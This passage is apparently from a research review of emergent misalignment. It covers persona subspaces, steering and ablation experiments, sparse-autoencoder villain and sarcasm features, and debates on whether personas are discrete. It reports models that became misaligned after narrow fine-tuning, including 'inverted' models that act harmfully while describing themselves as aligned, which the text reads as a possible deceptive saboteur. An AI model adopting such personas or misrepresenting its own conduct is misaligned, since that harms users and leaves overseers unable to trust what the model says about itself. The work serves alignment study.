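| Remove the subspace from a model that is already misaligned | 36% fewer than before | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Inject the subspace into the original model at the highest dose | 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |

When Nadaf removed the subspace during training, the model gave no misaligned replies to any of the 83 groups of questions. The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues found (cosine 0.565), so removing it might simply have changed how assistant-like the model was. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out the overlap, and the misalignment rate was still 0%.

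The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Its adherence to the trained behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.902 to 0. The model may therefore need the subspace to act as a reckless adviser on any subject, so we can't conclude that the subspace's role is to spread bad behaviour from one domain to others. The two scores also aren't independent, because both come from the same alignment scale, and a model that gives aligned answers everywhere must score badly on adherence.

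Injection is the reverse test and needs no fine-tuning. In Nadaf's steering experiment, described earlier, injection at five increasing doses gave misalignment rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A straight line fitted to these rates rises by 22 percentage points for every 0.1 added to the coefficient, with a wide 95% interval of 5 to 40 points. At the highest of these doses, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight selected questions, by 36 points on average.

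The percentages curve upwards, but the probit transform makes them straighter. From 0.3% onwards, the transformed values are −2.7, −1.6, −0.8 and −0.1, so the last two steps are almost equal. The first step is larger, but 0.3% of 700 replies is only about two replies, so its position on the probit scale is uncertain. There is no sign of a jump at this spacing of doses.

In a related experiment, Nadaf injected the vector and measured its effect using the log-probability margin. The margin passed his threshold for onset at a dose of 0.15. He then edited the original model's weights to clear the persona subspace and injected the vector again. Onset was still at 0.15, and about 97% of the persona directions he extracted from the edited model lay in the subspace he had tried to clear.

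Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who also prevented misalignment in models of two other sizes by removing a persona direction during training. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from that direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to the weights compensating for the steering by shifting towards the persona. Anthropic's method does the reverse, adding an unwanted trait during training so that the weights shift less towards it.

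### Why the studies disagree about the onset

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of examples in each training step. Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 changed sharply after eight steps of 128 examples each. Nghiem and colleagues found that activations in smaller models drifted over about 60 steps. Their steps had roughly 16 examples each, judging by the size of their datasets and the number of checkpoints. Both figures come to about 1,000 examples, so the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 was not necessarily faster. The match may be a coincidence, because the models, data and learning rates all differed.

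The number of examples isn't a fair basis for comparison either. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced misalignment by 76.5% by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Training loss, which Zhang and colleagues used, is a better basis because it reflects what the model has learned. It would still not explain why GPT-4o learned the task almost as well with so much less misalignment.

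The choice of judge and scoring rule can matter even more. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 replies in two ways. They classed 25.4% as unsafe using their own judge, but only 4.3% as misaligned using the rules from the original misalignment experiment. If onset is defined as the point when 5% of replies have gone wrong, it comes much later under the second method. The probit lines had similar slopes under both.

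Misalignment from insecure code also tends to be more severe in larger models. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between parameter count and severity, with consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters. Most of the evidence for gradual change comes from fine-tuning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on bad advice, so it doesn't contradict what happened in DeepSeek. No one has yet measured a model of DeepSeek's size at every training step.

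The late change in DeepSeek might also be more continuous than it looks. By step 8 its coding score was close to its maximum, so further learning could hardly raise it. On the probit scale, going from 93% to 99.9% is a slightly larger change than going from 50% to 93%. If insecure code follows the same kind of line as bad advice, with a lower intercept, misalignment would stay too rare to detect until the coding score was nearly perfect, and then rise quickly. This is only a guess, because Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test code or models nearly as large. If correct, it would also explain why medical advice, which is closer in subject to questions about harm, had its effect so much earlier.

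## Whether the misaligned model is one coherent character

Fine-tuning can flip a model from one character to another only if the misaligned model has a coherent character. A model that praises dictators after narrow fine-tuning may have taken on the persona of a villain, or it may switch between several unpleasant characters. It may also have no stable character and answer badly when a question resembles its training data. The misalignment rate can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only how often the model gives bad replies.

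### The persona account

According to Marks and colleagues, pre-training gives a model a distribution over personas. This includes many hypotheses about what an AI assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each fine-tuning example, a request x with a reply y, then acts as evidence about which hypothesis is right:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × P(y | x, persona)

Fine-tuning a model on a reply shifts weight toward the personas that would probably have given it. Someone who slips security holes into a user's code is more likely than a typical assistant to be a malicious person, a saboteur or a sarcastic joker. All three personas gain weight, and they would also give bad answers on other subjects. Marks and colleagues explain a harmless case in the same way. Betley and co-workers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it also claimed that the United States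 has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

On this account, a misaligned model need not be one consistent character. Fine-tuning still leaves a distribution over personas, and both chance and the conversation so far affect which one appears. We should therefore expect a mixture of personas across replies, and their proportions could change slowly or quickly during training.

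Marks and colleagues also posted their essay on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that their account could have explained the opposite result just as well. The commenter argued that since most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, the account would also have fit a model that stayed friendly after the training. One author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. By one estimate in the thread, about a sixth of them give every user of a computer full access to a file when nobody asked for that. The commenter still disagreed about the code but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

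The commenter's point about careless programmers matters less when there are many training examples. Suppose there are 99 careless programmers for every malicious one, and the malicious one is twice as likely as a careless one to write each example. After ten examples, the odds of malice rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of 91%.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for the account. An ideal learner would be certain after 6,000 examples, yet the original misaligned model gave bad answers only 20% of the time, even on the selected questions. Either fine-tuning shifts weight between personas much less than Bayes' rule would, or the persona it favours behaves badly only some of the time.

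### Features for villains and for sarcasm

If the account is right, the model should already represent bad characters before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning should make those representations more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for them in OpenAI's GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

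h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For any token, nearly all the coefficients a are zero. Researchers call each direction d a feature, and its coefficient measures how active the feature is. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pre-training text, so its features should mostly reflect concepts that GPT-4o learned before post-training.

Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, the researchers took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in misaligned models and steered the original model with each one. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of replies incoherent. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Steering GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. Its activity also separated all the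 misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The model's internal state can therefore move towards a character well before sampled replies show it.

The other nine features make it less likely that the misaligned model is one coherent character. Several relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for sarcastic characters in fiction. The features also differ in their effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

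The fine-tuned models also differed from each other. Those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy. No model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. A mixture of several characters could explain this, but so could one character with traits from several features.

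Some models named a character. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before answering, for wrong answers. After this training, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or mentioned AntiGPT in its reasoning, whereas the original model had often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the steering in four open models. They chose 25 to 39 promising features per model by reading their descriptions, then sampled 30 replies to each of eight questions at various steering strengths. About one in five of these features caused misalignment.

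| Model | Strongest feature | Highest misalignment rate under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

The 62% comes from one feature in one model, but it is well above the 35% that fine-tuning on bad advice produced in that model. Features chosen at random almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the misalignment isn't a general side effect of steering.

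Gemma 3's replies were in the voice of a self-proclaimed harmful assistant with cruel plans, though some added that the plans were hypothetical. The replies with this caveat look like blends of a villain and the cautious default assistant. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced quite different speakers for the same prompt. One wanted to be worshipped by the whole world, another set rules for how men and women should behave, and the third called for mass mobilisation.

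Steering shows which characters a model can play, but fine-tuning may have brought out a different one. If the character were the same, subtracting its feature should make the fine-tuned model behave well again. Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the strongest feature in Qwen or Gemma 2 didn't do this reliably across training domains. Subtracting a different Gemma 2 feature, the one for the speaker who wanted to be worshipped, brought the misalignment rate close to 1% in every domain.

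They also searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned replies, with 32% incoherent. Fine-tuning on model-written requests and replies on the same themes produced up to 10.8% misaligned replies, with 5% incoherent.

The 4.6% comes from a version in which the documents appeared as the assistant's replies to user requests, so by the formula above they should have counted as evidence about the assistant. This weakens one answer Marks and colleagues could give, that a story about a villain isn't such evidence. Perhaps web prose sounds too unlike any assistant to shift the weights, but their account doesn't predict this by itself.

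### Models that act harmfully and call themselves aligned

A model that has become an openly evil character should also describe itself as one. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each model 350 questions ten times each, on topics such as stereotypes and dangerous activities. A judge model scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as harmful. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They repeated this comparison with Llama 3.1 70B.

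| Training data | Questions with a harmful reply in ten tries, Qwen | Chose the misaligned description, Qwen | Chose the misaligned description, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
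| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

Weckauff and colleagues say the models trained on financial, sports and medical advice have coherent personas, because the models' behavior matches how they describe themselves. The researchers call the other models inverted personas.

The same split appeared when each model saw one of its own replies next to a reply of the opposite kind, written by the original Qwen, and had to say which it was more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice chose its own harmful replies 99% of the time. The model trained on insecure code chose its own harmful replies only 14% of the time, but its own harmless ones 97% of the time. The inversion is only partial, because the inverted models still rated themselves as more misaligned than the original Qwen rated itself. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they scored 0.28 to 0.41 and the original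 Qwen scored 0.04.

A defender of the persona account could reply that an inverted persona is a coherent character who lies. Marks and colleagues list a saboteur among the characters that insecure code makes more likely, and a saboteur would claim to be trustworthy. The training data fits this reading, since hidden security holes are a covert harm. Vetter and colleagues, who used the same legal and security datasets, also note that the datasets' creators had filtered out overtly harmful answers.

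Weckauff and colleagues suggest a less coherent character, in which training strengthens the traits behind harmful conduct without changing those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, they found that the directions for harmful conduct and self-assessment were nearly at right angles. But this was true of every model, so it doesn't explain why some models are coherent and others aren't.

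The topic of the data may not explain the difference either. Edward Turner and co-workers created all three datasets that led to coherent personas, while Chua and co-workers created the legal and security data and Betley and co-workers the insecure code. The difference could therefore come from how each team wrote its examples. Chua and co-workers also released a medical dataset, and fine-tuning Qwen on it would help separate the two explanations. A coherent persona would suggest that the topic is responsible, and an inverted persona would suggest that the writing style is.

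### Whether the ability to play characters deteriorates

The persona account assumes that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays but not its ability to play distinct characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that this ability also deteriorates. They had four models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values in the role of each of 100 people, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. The models rated each item from 0 to 5, ten times per role. Costa and Vicente compared the models' answers before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code.

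Fine-tuning on insecure code made the ratings more extreme in every model. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

The answers also became less consistent when questions were repeated. Consistency, measured as one divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers, fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. The spread of the answers therefore grew roughly fourfold and two-and-a-half-fold, respectively. Because secure code also caused a large drop, much of the lost consistency comes from fine-tuning in general.

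Large swings in ratings occurred mostly after fine-tuning on insecure code. GPT-4o's ratings of the same statement in the same role then differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two after fine-tuning on secure code and none before fine-tuning. None of the models had a statistically detectable drop in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The evidence that characters merge is weaker. They became less alike in one respect, as the differences between the average ratings of the 100 people grew by 70% after fine-tuning on insecure code. But more extreme answers would increase these differences even if each character became cruder.

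Costa and Vicente also recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B for 1,000 personas and estimated the effective number of independent directions in which the personas varied. At the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, a drop 7 percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, insecure code lowered it by only half a percentage point more than secure code. The comparison uses one training run of each kind.

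They accept that a model could both lose some of its ability to play characters and shift towards darker ones. But their results don't fit the simplest version of that shift. Original models told to play toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, when they answered without a role, rated care and fairness highly, along with nearly everything else.

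The results from Weckauff and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. If training on insecure code produces a model that calls itself aligned, the model should endorse care and fairness, but that wouldn't explain why it endorses nearly everything else as strongly.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a switch to an evil persona is the wrong explanation, because harmful answers depend on how similar a question is to the training data. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts to get a centre c, and measured the distance of each test prompt, with activation h, as

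distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

They did this for twelve combinations of model and dataset, using 822 prompts from real chatbot users. A judge model scored each fine-tuned model's replies for evilness from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance into groups of at most 20 and averaged the scores in each group. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so replies to more distant prompts tended to be less evil. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07, so prompts close to the training data weren't simply more provocative.

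The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable single replies are, because averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the variation unrelated to distance. If that variation is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts is enough to produce −0.73 across groups.

Li and colleagues then made four original models evil with a system prompt and compared them with versions fine-tuned on insecure code. Distance and evilness correlated at −0.75 on average in the fine-tuned models and at −0.08 in the prompted ones. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't produce a general evil persona. But the prompted models varied widely. The correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and fine-tuning Olmo gave almost the same correlation as prompting it.

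This is good evidence against a character who is equally evil on every subject. It is still consistent with the persona account, because the persona that appears depends on the context. A question that resembles the training data may bring out the bad adviser, while a question unlike the training data brings out the default assistant. An evil system prompt applies equally to every question, so there is no reason for similarity to the training data to matter.

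But an account in which context can bring out any persona is hard to refute, as the commenter complained. It would be more convincing if it predicted which questions bring out which persona, as the distance measure does.

Li and colleagues also deny that all such models share one direction for misalignment. In Olmo, the directions they extracted after training on medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

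Formatting the same data as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment rate across several models and datasets.

Models trained on code differ from the others in several of these experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a single misaligned character. They may still share some representations with the other models. Nadaf's subspace for reckless speakers overlapped across code and advice, and classifiers that Weckauff and colleagues trained on one fine-tuned model's activations also worked on others. But a shared representation of harm wouldn't make the characters the same.

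### Two questions in one conversation

These experiments all compare models or average over separate replies. One could test whether a model keeps to one character by asking it two questions in the same conversation and counting how often both answers are bad.

Take a model that gives bad replies 20% of the time. If every reply is an independent draw, both answers will be bad in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of conversations. If the model settles on a character once per conversation, and the bad character always answers badly, both will be bad in 20%. In general, let q be the chance of a bad reply in a particular conversation. Then

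P(both bad) = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance is zero for independent draws and largest when every conversation is either entirely good or entirely bad. The table includes two intermediate cases, in which the bad character sometimes behaves well.

| How often the bad character appears | How often it answers badly | Both answers bad | Second answer bad, given a bad first |
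|---|---|---|---|
| No separate character, independent draws | – | 4% | 20% |
| 40% of conversations | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 25% of conversations | 80% | 16% | 80% |
| 20% of conversations | 100% | 20% | 100% |

A hundred conversations would be enough to tell 4% from 20%, since sampling error would be about 2 to 4 percentage points. Telling 4% from 10% reliably would take a few hundred.

Separate samples can't replace this test, as the ten tries by Weckauff and colleagues show. If every reply had a 20% chance of being harmful, 89% of questions (1 − 0.8¹⁰) would get at least one harmful reply in ten tries, which is close to what they found for most of their models. If a fifth of the questions always got harmful replies and the rest never did, the figure would be 20% however many tries they made. In all their models, the share of questions with a harmful reply was higher for ten tries than for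 one, so at least some questions got both harmful and harmless replies. But each try was a fresh conversation, so the mixed replies could come from two characters or from one erratic one.

Differences between questions can distort the two-question test too. Suppose the model gives bad answers 20% of the time on average over all questions, but 40% of the time on each of the two in the test. Independent draws would then make both answers bad in 16% of conversations, which someone expecting 4% could mistake for a persistent character. The observed rate should instead be compared with the product of the two questions' own rates, measured separately. The questions should also have similar rates. If one gets bad answers 40% of the time and the other 5%, both can be bad in at most 5% of conversations, and independent draws already give 2%.

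The influence of the first answer on the second is harder to deal with. A model has no hidden place to store a choice between replies, such as the object it picked in a game of twenty questions. If the conversation has a character, the first reply must have established it, and only the text of that reply can carry it forward. We therefore can't separate the character from the first answer's influence, but we can ask whether the text carries forward a whole character or only a tone.

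As with hysteresis under steering, one check is to give the original model the same conversation, including the bad first answer. If the fine-tuned model answers badly much more often than the original after the same text, fine-tuning must have made the bad character easier to continue. The text alone probably explains some of the persistence. Li and colleagues also put eight evil answers in the prompts of original models, and the replies to other questions then scored an average of 17 out of 100 for evilness.

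Another check is to vary the kind of bad answer that comes first. The experimenter could insert an openly cruel answer in some conversations and a polite but dangerous one in others, then ask for advice on a new subject and whether the model is aligned. After the cruel answer, a model that continues the character should give openly cruel advice and describe itself as misaligned. After the polite one, it should give advice that is covertly bad and describe itself as trustworthy. If all kinds of bad reply become more likely after either answer, the model is probably continuing a general tendency to answer badly rather than a particular character.

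## What the curves show about persona boundaries

Dose-response curves don't establish whether personas are separate or shade into each other. Researchers can move a model from one persona to another in small steps, which might suggest a continuum, but most of the change often happens within a few of those steps, as it might if the personas were separate. A better proposal is to place a boundary where coherent intermediate characters are rare, though where that boundary falls, if there is one, depends on how researchers push the model and on what they mean by "persona".

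### The argument from continuity

1. Researchers can change a model's persona by turning a continuous control, such as the steering coefficient.
2. No setting of the control is special.
3. Therefore there is no boundary between the personas.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which things associated with a language model, if any, we should identify as minds. They think personas could help answer this, but they note that if characters change into each other continuously, drawing a line around any one of them would be arbitrary.

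The weak point is the claim that no setting is special. A freezer's temperature can be lowered continuously, and the zero on its dial is like any other number, but water still freezes there. Half-frozen water is a mixture of ice and liquid, not a third substance. We have to look at the water to find out which settings are special, because the dial is continuous either way.

A steered model is more like a weighted coin, because its probabilities normally change without a jump. We could adjust the coin's weighting gradually from always tails to always heads, and every toss would still land on one or the other. Steering could change the odds of Qwen and Alex in the same way.

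The argument would work if it started from the replies. If they formed a single cluster at every coefficient, and each step moved that cluster a little from Qwen's manner towards Alex's, any line between the two would be a convention. Some traits may behave like this, but the evil scores of gpt-oss-20b probably don't, because they were mostly very high or very low.

### The argument from abruptness

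1. Behaviour changes steeply at a transition point.
2. A steep change marks a difference in kind.
3. Therefore personas are discrete.

A steady rise in log-odds can produce a steep change between any two alternatives. Suppose a steering vector adds 10 to the log-odds of "couch" over "sofa" for each unit of the coefficient. The share of "couch" climbs from 10% to 90% within 0.44 units. This curve could look exactly like a persona curve even though the model has only switched between synonyms.

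How steep the change looks also depends on how much of the curve researchers plot. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had a roughly linear effect on the in-character answer between coefficients of −1 and 1, and that the effect tapered off outside that range. Researchers who tested only coefficients between −1 and 1 could use the result in the argument from continuity, but if they plotted the full grid of steering strengths and shots, they would see two regions with a boundary between them and could use the same model in the argument from abruptness.

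The transition point also moves when a second control changes, so it isn't a property of the persona alone. In the belief-dynamics model, for instance, a persona takes over after fewer shots if steering already pushes the model toward it.

A claim such as "the model turns narcissistic after 36 examples" is incomplete without the other conditions it depends on. That dependence doesn't prove that personas shade into each other, since salt lowers the freezing point of water and ice is still different from liquid water.

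Boiling shows that whether a change is abrupt at all can depend on the route. At ordinary pressure, water boils abruptly at 100 °C. The boiling point rises with pressure, but only up to about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, where liquid and vapour stop being distinct. If we raise the pressure above that point, heat the water past 374 °C and then lower the pressure again, the liquid becomes vapour without ever boiling. This route starts and ends in the same states as ordinary boiling, so the lack of an abrupt change along it is not a good reason to conclude that water and steam are the same thing.

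### A shortage of coherent intermediates

Another proposal is to define a boundary by the replies instead of the curve. Two personas have a boundary between them if few of the coherent replies at intermediate settings blend the two. Suppose that of 100 replies at the transition point, 38 are in the Qwen persona, 36 are in the Alex persona, 6 coherently blend the two and 20 are incoherent. Blends are then 6 of the 80 coherent replies, or 7.5%. Counting the incoherent replies as blends would raise the figure to 26% of all replies and make the change look much more gradual than it was.

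A lack of intermediate replies marks an interesting boundary between personas only if the personas differ in several traits that could vary separately. There is also nothing between "sofa" and "couch", but that is a single word choice. For example, if the name, claimed origin, tone and willingness to help with crimes each have two possible values, there are 16 combinations. If nearly all replies show the same two of the 16, the traits come in bundles, and calling those bundles separate personas is informative.

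Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in counting a pattern as real if it allows a more efficient description of the data than listing every detail. They apply this criterion to the beliefs and desires of chatbot characters, but it could also help to measure how many characters a set of replies contains.

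If half the trait scores at the midpoint of a sweep are around 5 and half are around 95, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group, an efficient code based on one wide bell curve needs about 7.5 bits per score. A code based on two narrow curves needs 5.4 bits, 1 for the group and 4.4 for the score within it. Over 200 replies, the second code saves more than 400 bits, far more than are needed to describe the extra curve. If all the replies scored around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, one curve would need only 4.4 bits per score, and a second would be unnecessary.

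Beckmann and Butlin similarly suggest that activation space contains regions that the model tends to enter and is hard to move out of, with natural boundaries between them, and that each region corresponds to a coherent persona. They see partial evidence for three such regions, which correspond to the default assistant, the evil character of emergent misalignment, and "Aura". Aura is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the seemingly conscious entity that people email him about after long conversations with a chatbot.

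This evidence supports the regions more strongly than it supports gaps between them. Beckmann and Butlin use the conversation in which a user persuaded Qwen that it was conscious as evidence for Aura. Qwen's projection onto the Assistant Axis fell steadily over that conversation, so the model spent several turns at intermediate positions. A continuum would produce the same trace, although there could be a gap in another direction that a single axis doesn't show.

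Beckmann and Butlin also argue that the assistant region is hard to leave, because it takes conversational pressure to move a model out of it. But Lu and colleagues, who recorded the conversation, conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant, since ordinary talk about emotional problems was enough to cause drift. For the evil region, they cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training on bad medical advice moves models in a very similar direction to training on extreme sports. However, one team wrote both datasets, and Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code in Olmo.

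The low dimensionality of persona space doesn't make personas discrete either, as Beckmann and Butlin accept. In the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, between 4 and 19 components account for 70% of the variation among role vectors, but a space with few dimensions can still be continuous.

### Blends that only some routes reach

The pediatrician and the trial lawyer are a difficult case for the proposal. By the rarity test, there is a boundary between them on the straight route, where the model contradicted itself, but not on the curved route, where it produced coherent blends. This pair is among the more extreme ones, but the problem is common. The curved route is more than 1.2 times as long as the straight one for about 60% of random pairs, and Xu and colleagues recommend the curved route for those pairs.

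If a persona boundary required that no route produce coherent blends, there would be hardly any boundaries, because a system prompt can describe a firm but conciliatory professional. If one route that fails to produce them were enough, there would be boundaries nearly everywhere, since sufficiently strong steering makes almost any text break down.

A claim about a persona boundary is more useful if it includes the route between the personas. For example, other researchers can test the claim that "straight-line steering at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B produces few coherent blends of these two characters." Researchers could also define the boundary by ordinary use and measure how often blends appear in a large sample of real conversations. A pair of personas might have a boundary under one definition and not the other.

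The curved routes don't show that activation space has no gaps either. Xu and colleagues link each persona to five neighbours per estimated dimension. For Llama, with about 22 dimensions, that makes about 110 neighbours out of 2,000 personas. With so many links, a route can step across a sparsely populated area.

Gaps could also come from the choice of personas. Xu and colleagues found professions in dense clusters and fictional characters in more isolated neighbourhoods. A gap around a pirate could mean that the model represents few characters like pirates, or that the collection contains few. They found that the differences in curvature remain when they compare areas of equal density, but this result concerns the shape of the surface and doesn't show whether it has holes.

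### What "persona" refers to

The replies that make up a persona may come from one conversation or from thousands, and researchers use the word for at least three things:

- the model's overall disposition, meaning how often it behaves in each way across all conversations
- the character that appears in one conversation
- a trait profile, meaning a list of scores for traits such as formality or cruelty

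The same data can show a gradual change in the overall disposition and an abrupt change in which character appears in a given conversation. Suppose every conversation has either Qwen or Alex throughout, and steering raises the probability of Alex. We can represent the random choice at the start of a conversation by a number between 0 and 1, with Alex appearing whenever the number is below his probability. If we keep that number fixed and rerun the conversation at each steering coefficient, we can see where the character switches from Qwen to Alex.

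| Steering coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with Alex | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Conversation with random number 0.3 | Qwen | Qwen | Alex | Alex | Alex |
| Conversation with random number 0.7 | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen | Alex | Alex |
| Average formality, if Qwen scores 80 and Alex 40 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 42 |

The model's disposition changes gradually, but each conversation changes abruptly, and different conversations do so at different coefficients. The average trait profile also changes gradually. At a coefficient of 2, the average formality is 60, although no speaker in the data has a formality of 60.

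So two researchers can agree about every reply and still disagree about whether the change was sudden. A developer who wants to know how many users will meet Alex needs the share of conversations in which he appears, but that share matters much less to a user who is already talking to him.

### Superposed characters and conversation threads

Philosophers who write about chatbots also differ over which of these things matters. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) returns to the role-play view he set out with McDonell and Reynolds. It describes the simulated characters, or simulacra, as being in superposition, meaning that several remain possible at once. Shanahan and Singler's *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the model refines its role as the conversation progresses.

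On this view, the transition point is where two characters have equal weight, and no intermediate character needs to exist. Before the first word of a reply, it may not yet be settled whether the user is talking to Qwen or Alex. But the superposition could also include a character who combines the two and has a separate weight. The view therefore doesn't predict whether blends are common, so finding out requires an experiment.

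Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies this quasi-agent with a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation thread, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells his comparison of this entity to an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart even though computers around the world handle it.

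Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's requirements for an interlocutor, which include persisting through a conversation and having coherent apparent beliefs and desires. These two requirements conflict if the persona changes partway. If Qwen answers for five turns and Alex for the next five, the thread persists, but no single set of beliefs and desires fits all ten replies. Chalmers considers counting each persona as a separate interlocutor. He says such interlocutors would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified", but he rejects this option and holds that one interlocutor has changed character.

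Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics and largely leaves out the experience of the interaction. Dose-response curves have the same limitation, since they measure what the model does, not what talking to it is like.

Beckmann and Butlin defend two alternatives without claiming that either is correct. The first is that a new mind begins whenever the persona in a conversation changes. The second is that a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a given persona, so everyone who talks to the persona Aura in the same model meets the same mind. They concede that, on the first view, the new mind would start out with another mind's memories, because the model still has access to the internal states it computed before the change.

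Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a persona carries over from one reply to the next. A model stores some of its activations for earlier text and uses them when it writes later text. They took a conversation that had turned Qwen 3 32B into Aura and, without changing the transcript, edited the stored activations for the model's own replies, shifting the component along the Assistant Axis by about 15%. They asked the model who it was ten times with the edit and ten times without it. The unedited model called itself a ghost in the machine every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model.

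On twelve further questions, a judge scored the replies from 0 (fully assistant) to 9 (fully Aura), and the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1. The model's self-description flipped completely, while its other answers moved only part of the way on average. This suggests that the model's persona depends partly on its own earlier internal states. But the edit is a form of steering, and Beckmann and Butlin report only one strength, so we can't tell whether the self-description would also have flipped over a narrow range of strengths.

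Other philosophers disagree about whether a lasting character exists. Birch (2025), whom Keeling and Street quote, thinks it is an illusion. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each process one step of a conversation, and in his view only the transcript connects the steps. Keeling and Street reply that the character emerges in the interaction between the user and the model, as each tries to predict the other, so it can survive a change of server or even of model.

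If they are right, most steering experiments leave out part of what produces the character. A fixed list of questions doesn't change in response to what Alex says, whereas a real user might start calling him by name and asking about his career, which would help to sustain the character.

These accounts predict the same curves. Whether Alex is a new individual or a changed Qwen, we should expect the same replies at every coefficient. Dose-response evidence matters mainly for the view that each persona is a separate mind, because that view depends on personas we can tell apart. It would be hard to defend if intermediate characters were as common and as stable as the assistant.

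### Partial role-play

When Gemma introduces itself as Judge LawBot, the character in that conversation combines the assistant's identity with some of a judge's manner, so it is not clearly on either side of the boundary between assistant and judge. One conversation does not establish Gemma's overall disposition after that prompt, since repeated runs with the same prompt may also produce the plain assistant or a human judge.

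Lu and colleagues' labels depend on whether the reply mentions being an AI, which is awkward for some roles. One is the robot, their own example of a role with both a partial and a full vector. A robot might well mention being an AI while staying completely in character.

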